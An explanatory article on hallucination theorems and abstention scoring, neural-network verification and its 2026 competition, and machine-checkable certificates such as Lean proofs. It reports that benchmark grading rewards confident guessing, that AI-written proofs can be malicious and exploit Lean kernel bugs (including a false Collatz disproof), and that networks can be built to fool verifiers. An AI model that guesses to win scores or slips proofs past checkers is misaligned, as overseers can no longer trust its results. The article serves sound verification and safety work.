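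The share of training statements whose subject appears only once in the data is an estimate of how often the next statement will concern something new. This is because, if you remove one statement at random, its subject is absent from the remaining data exactly when it appeared only once. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses it to prove that a calibrated model hallucinates at close to that rate. The proof assumes that the training documents are independent and true, that each contains at most one fact, and that users give no prompt. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the training data give no clue to which unseen statements are true.

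Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, then with probability at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and sr at 20%, a calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time if users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. With 100,000 examples and the same sr, the third term is 0.33, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For large N the bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%.

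The theorem does not predict errors about national capitals, which appear many times in the training text, or in arithmetic, which follows rules. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. Errors can also come from a model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count, and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. A related model, R1, answered correctly after spelling out the word.

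### Whether a model has to be calibrated

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict text. It tends to make δ small, because whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor would improve the predictions. Later stages of training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

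Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|, regardless of how much probability the model gives it. When true statements are rare, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and a larger training set doesn't change this. The assumption means that the training data gives no evidence about which unseen statements are true, so the result applies to facts such as birthdays but not to conclusions that a model could infer from its training data.

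These theorems concern a generator used without a checker. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors when a model summarises or translates a given document, because a checker that compared the output with the source could filter out the mistakes.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more general conclusion with a technique that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. Suppose a computer can list a set of models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then define a "ground truth" in which the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. A program can compute this ground truth by running the models, yet every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each sᵢ instead differs from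 the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The proof works for any architecture, training data or prompt.

But the construction defines the correct answers based on the models' outputs. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, some other answer is defined as correct. The theorem thus shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which does not imply that a given model is wrong about ours. Actual questions that a model is bound to get wrong are contrived. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. A sensible reply would be that it can't comply, but the paper counts a refusal as a failure.

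A model can make errors on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely in practice, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests. For any distribution of users' questions, some finite list covers 99.9% of what they ask, and a large enough table could hold the answers. The obstacle is then the size of the table, so the limits on capacity and training data still apply.

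Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks that are too hard for some or all models. Listing every n-letter string from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, and no program can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These limits also apply to conventional software. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain errors on problems that a model can compute, which include recalling birthdays. Their main theorem also doesn't cover models that can consult outside sources such as databases.

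### What it costs to answer "I don't know"

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that always abstains never gives a false answer but is useless, so what matters is how many correct answers a model has to withhold to avoid false ones.

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) shows that a program that always halts and avoids false answers in mathematics must withhold some answers that have a proof. Take a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and suppose that a program always halts, answers yes to every sentence the theory proves and no to every sentence it refutes. It may abstain on the rest. Logicians can construct a sentence G that amounts to "the program does not answer yes to G". If the program answers yes, the theory can refute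 G by tracing the computation, so the program should have answered no. If it gives any other response, the theory can prove G in the same way, so the program should have answered yes. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such program can exist. This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it gives no estimate of how often deployed models err.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the effect of abstaining on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table shows the percentages of answers before and after this change, calculated from the published scores.

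| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 10 right ones, while GPT-5 avoided 30 and lost 7. This method cannot catch the remaining wrong answers, because the models gave them consistently.

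Longer outputs give a model more chances to err. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, it has a 36% chance of being free of errors. The model can abstain in part by leaving out doubtful claims, and statistical methods can use labelled examples to set how doubtful a claim must be to be left out.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining. They argue that developers end up selecting for guessing when they use such scores to choose between models and training methods. In the SimpleQA results, abstaining more often lowered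 the accuracy of all four models, which shows the incentive but not how much it has influenced developers. Users may also encourage guessing. Imamura cites experiments in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold, a model that is right with probability q gains on average by answering only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the consistency check scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain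 on every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a good result under stated penalties may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Error and abstention rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. During 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which got 57% of the questions right and therefore about 37% wrong. It later reported 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It gets 79% right and about 12% wrong, and declines to answer or only partly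 answers the remaining 9%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so an easier test can't explain the improvement.

Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis puts that share at only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, the lowest of any model. But versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, so Carbon scores no higher than 64. It therefore gets at most about 66% of the questions right and leaves about a third or more unanswered or only partly answered. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest share, at 8%, which shows that a model can keep false answers rare without having learned many facts.

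## Proving a property of a network for every input

A test error rate can, at best, guarantee how well a network performs on average. Network verification instead uses a program called a verifier, which takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. The region usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic.

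### A network with two units

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In most verification research this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

Consider a network with two inputs and two units, whose output is

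y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs can take any value from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5.

The quickest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's value lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for the inputs the units share. The first sum reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so both sums cannot be 2 at once.

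A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which touches it at both ends of the range. Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel, and x₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This is closer, but still above 2.5.

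The remaining slack comes from the lines. At z = 0, for example, the line gives 1 and ReLU gives 0. If we know whether a unit is active, we don't need a line, because an active unit returns its sum and an inactive one returns 0. That leaves four cases:

- If both units are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
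- If neither is active, y = 0.

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2, which proves the property. The inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2, so no method could prove an upper limit below 2.

### Reluplex and the number of cases

Splitting into cases gives an exact answer for any ReLU network, but n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 units, which can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Before *Reluplex* appeared in 2017, verifiers that didn't simplify ReLU networks could handle only about 20 units.

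Reluplex searches for a counterexample. For the small network, it would look for values that satisfy the limits on x₁ and x₂, the equations for the two sums, the two ReLU relations and y > 2.5. Without the ReLU relations, this would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, solves efficiently. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, for its values before and after ReLU, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after five repairs. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active.

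Nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The Reluplex paper proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of clauses such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The sum over n clauses therefore reaches n only if some choice satisfies them all. A verifier that handled every ReLU network in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP, an open question.

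One of the researchers' ten ACAS Xu properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. Proving another property for 41 networks took four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others.

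Some properties turned out to be false. Reluplex disproved one by finding an encounter in which the network departed from the lookup table it was meant to copy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so they rejected the specification instead of changing the networks.

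### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers now use a strategy called branch and bound, in which they compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit of the small network. If that unit is inactive, y equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2, so this branch needs no further work. If it is active, the relaxation still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits on the second unit as well. It examines three cases instead of four. The reduction can be far greater in a large network, where one good bound may settle a huge number of cases.

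The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) combines branch and bound with bound propagation, which carries linear bounds back through the layers from the output to the inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains the two Greek letters. An upper bound on the output needs a line below ReLU for each unit that counts negatively towards the output, and α is the slope of that line. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others.

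The β parameters let the verifier use the constraints that splitting adds. Suppose that the small network's output also had x₁ added to it. When both units are inactive, the output is just x₁, and the input range alone gives a maximum of 1. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are then both at most 0, and adding them shows that x₁ is at most 0 too. To use these constraints, the verifier subtracts β₁(x₁ + x₂) and β₂(x₁ − x₂) from the output, with β₁ and β₂ at least 0. Neither product is positive, so subtracting them cannot lower the expression, and its maximum over the input range is still a valid upper bound. With both parameters at ½, the terms cancel and the bound is 0.

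Every permitted choice of α and β gives a true bound, though a poor choice gives a loose one. The verifier can therefore tune them with the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train a network. The calculations also run in parallel on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues report speeds up to a thousand times those of earlier branch-and-bound verifiers that relied on linear programming.

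Small input regions are much easier to verify than large ones. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums in the small network are always positive. The output is then exactly 2x₁, so the verifier doesn't need to relax or split anything. This helps explain why verifiers can handle some very large networks when they only have to check small changes to one input.

### The 2026 competition

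Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The previous year's competition had 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools in its final ranking (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

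A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Nearly a third of all instances came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

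The table shows its results on some of the other benchmarks. The image benchmarks mostly concern local robustness, which means that the network's label stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than a stated amount.

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters in the largest network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Rules about encounters | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming components | Limits on error, and larger outputs for larger inputs | 37 million | 194 of 194 |
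| Power-grid control | Limits on violations of physical and operating constraints | 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | Local robustness | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Local robustness | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | Local robustness | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, although Reluplex had taken hours on some of them. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, and a language model with 8 billion parameters is nearly 60 times larger. The vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, were much harder to verify than VGGNet16 even with only two or three layers, so size is not the only obstacle.

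A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much harder it is to prove a property than to refute one. It searches for counterexamples by adjusting the input step by step, then tries to prove the property using bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but proved only 544 properties, 27% of the winner's total.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounted for 955 of the 1,135 penalties, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark its own team designed to expose unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples from the usual searches.

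These counts are minimums because a claim that a property holds comes with no proof that can be checked, so the organisers detect a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They have not yet used the known answers that some benchmarks offer. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that the property held in all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT also had ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one is weak evidence.

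Anyone relying on a verifier's result must therefore trust the verifier itself. This can mean trusting a tool like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 92% of instances without a penalty. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds because an extensive search for extreme outputs found no violation. Its developer calls this unsound, but such answers earned the same points as other tools' proofs. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to attach a proof when it claims that a property holds.

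### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order in which a network adds the terms of a sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once.

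Rounding can introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT has a stricter mode, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the range always contains the true real-number result. This mode works on CPUs but not GPUs, and users can turn it off for speed.

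Even with perfect rounding of this kind, a verifier proves a statement about the real-number formula, and the deployed network may behave differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers, including an earlier version of the 2026 winner's method, on networks designed to exploit this difference. One of these networks classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. None of the verifiers reliably detected the problem.

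Ordinary networks contain no such traps, and rounding is likely to matter only when an output lies very close to a limit. The finding is more serious for anyone who gets a network from a supplier they don't trust, because a valid proof about the formula would not rule out sabotage. Szász and colleagues suggest verifying the network for one fixed environment. Bound propagation is sound there if it follows the deployed network's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. The proof then covers only that environment, so a new library or processor might require a new proof.

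The same difficulty arises when the competition's organisers check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly different one, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

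Suppose the property for the small network were that y is at most 2.00005. The property holds, but the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2, which is close enough to a violation to fall within the tolerance. Under the rules, both a tool that proved the property and one that submitted this input as a counterexample would earn credit. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and note that the standard program's output is itself rounded.

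### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal arithmetic, so it works for networks of any size. It turns the network into a new classifier, which adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the network gives noisy copies of an image a certain label with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns that label for every image within a distance of

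R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16 when σ = 0.5.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, for a given p, the worst case is a network whose label changes across a flat boundary. Noise carries the image across this boundary with probability 1 − p, so the image lies exactly R away from it. Moving the image straight towards the boundary by R puts it on the boundary, where the label's probability falls to one half.

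The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 spread evenly changes each value by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a typical image file. The same distance could instead change a single value from 0 to 1.

In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for the same noise. A radius of 2 would require about 218,000 copies, all with the same label. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to make the labels less accurate.

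### Robustness and correctness

Smoothing and most of the image benchmarks in VNN-COMP certify that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input because its output never changes.

Researchers settle for proving robustness because nobody can write "this image shows a cat" as a formula over pixels. A verifier needs a precise condition on the network's inputs and outputs, but as Clavière and colleagues point out, a network's expected behaviour is usually specified only by a set of examples. Those examples give the correct output only for the inputs they include.

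A network is right about an image's whole neighbourhood if it is robust there, its answer matches a person's label for the image, and changes of the permitted size can't alter what the image shows. The network's certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can establish this. One network in the 2026 competition correctly classified 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, correctly classified only 57.2% and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. These figures are averages over labelled test images. A user's new photograph has no label, so a certificate can show only that similar images would get the same answer.

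Some benchmarks replace the missing formula with another learned system. In one of them, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance, so a proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong. The text benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier checks that a classifier gives the same answer throughout the box, but a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside it.

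ACAS Xu is different because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. People can state rules about these quantities without referring to examples, and proving such a rule helps show whether the system does what it should. But the ten properties cover only parts of the input space, such as intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. The property holds for the network in 139 of the competition's 186 network-property pairs. Bak and Tran still found encounters in which aircraft guided by these networks collide.

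Clavière and colleagues therefore propose verifying the aircraft and the controller together. They define a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other, and compute a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach from a set of starting points. If this region never includes a collision, the system is safe from all those starting points, even if some advisories are poor. The proof relies on a mathematical model of flight, which assumes that both aircraft stay at the same altitude and fly at constant speed, and that the intruder never turns.

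## Attaching a checkable proof to each answer

A proof about a network has to cover every input in a region, and it usually gets harder to find as the network grows. Someone who only wants to rely on a single answer can often avoid that work. If checking the answer takes less computation than finding it, they can use any system to find it, however large or unreliable, because only the check has to be right.

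### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B and takes n multiplications, so the whole product takes n³ by the standard method. For n = 10,000 that is a trillion. Suppose an untrusted program returns a matrix C as the product AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes far less arithmetic than repeating the calculation:

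1. Toss a coin n times to get a list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final lists are identical, and otherwise reject it.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong one passes with probability at most one half. To see why, suppose that the entry of C in row i and column j is off by d, and fix every number in r except the jth. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two final lists at position i by d, so the lists must differ for at least one of these two equally likely values.

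For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If C has 51 in place of 50, the check detects the error with the lists (0, 1) and (1, 1) but misses it with (0, 0) and (1, 0).

One round takes at most 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take at most 6 billion, compared with a trillion for the full product. A wrong C passes all twenty rounds with a probability below one in a million. With the same 6 billion multiplications, a spot check could recompute 600,000 of the 100 million entries, so it would have a 0.6% chance of finding a single wrong one.

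The bound holds for every wrong C, including one designed to deceive, provided the program commits to C before anyone chooses r. If the program had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could return 51 and still pass the test. The test also needs exact arithmetic, since floating-point rounding can make the two lists differ slightly even when the product is right.

### Certificates for "no"

Freivalds' test needs only the program's answer. Other checks also need a certificate, such as the odd ring of rivals that shows a coach why no split into two teams exists. Finding the ring takes little extra work. The program puts one player on the first team, that player's rivals on the second, their rivals on the first, and so on. If two rivals land on the same team, the program traces each back, rival by rival, to the first player both trails share. Because the two rivals are on the same team, their trails are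 either both even or both odd in length, so the total number of steps is even. Adding the link between the two rivals closes the ring and makes its length odd.

Here the check takes about as long as the search, so the coach saves no time but benefits from a checker that is much simpler than the search.

A proposed split into three teams is as easy to check as a split into two. But when the answer is "no", nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. The alternative is an ordinary proof, which may be long. Proof assistants can check such a proof for any claim stated in a formal language.

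### What a Lean proof consists of

In the proof assistant Lean, a statement is a type, as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The following line states and proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

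```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement is P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. The proof term, after the :=, is a function that takes a pair h and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean's kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement. If the function instead returned ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, which is a proof of P ∧ Q, Lean would reject it.

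Proof terms for serious theorems are far too long to write by hand, so people and language models mostly write tactics, which are commands that run small programs to build the terms. Neither the tactics nor the models have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term, which serves as the certificate.

A proof can also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes equivalent statements equal, another lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty type, and the last lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Authors can also add their own axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove.

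In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that people can work on the parts of a long argument in any order. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem even if the theorem depends on an earlier result that still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap, because it lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including any that the author added, and Lean treats a `sorry` as an extra axiom.

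Because a proof term is data, Lean can export it for other programs to check. Chris Bailey wrote one such independent kernel, nanoda, in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and such a program might add a theorem without sending it to the kernel or change what a symbol in the statement means. The manual therefore recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a short "challenge" file containing the statement, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment), then exports it and has one or more kernels check the export outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proof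 uses only permitted axioms and that its statement matches the challenge, including every definition the statement depends on.

### Four questions about AI-written proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The following month Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used them as his example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He advised anyone who hears that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem to ask four questions:

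1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that formal statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, but machines can do most of the checking for the other questions. Buzzard noted that many of OpenAI's papers had not yet gone through all the tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

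Compiling can be a serious obstacle for a large proof. In 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running its Claude models worked for 11 days, generating about six billion tokens and producing 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms.

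Buzzard tried to compile the code on his own machine, in a sandbox in case it did any damage, but quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled there.

Few mathematicians own such a machine, but a person can run the check without a model and without understanding the proof. By contrast, experts took months to check Andrew Wiles's original proof in the 1990s. Two months into that effort, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

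### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is also software, and in the summer of 2026 AI models became good at finding its bugs. The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture. This is the conjecture that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI's help. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

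In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. The one in the official kernel concerned inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. A definition is *nested* when the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the existing type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. A malformed expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Since every other statement follows from False, Kumar could have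 used the bug to "prove" anything.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but when an expression picked out one component of a structure, the old version didn't verify the structure's type. The disproof put such an expression where the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

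On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator with only the official kernel did not protect against this bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. It did protect against a bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. That attack worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*.

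Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the official code. Checking a proof with an additional kernel helps only to the extent that the kernels have different bugs.

### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to attack the kernel. De Moura's account of 1 August mentions several mistakes Selsam had found, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes three more ways to prove False that Selsam reported.

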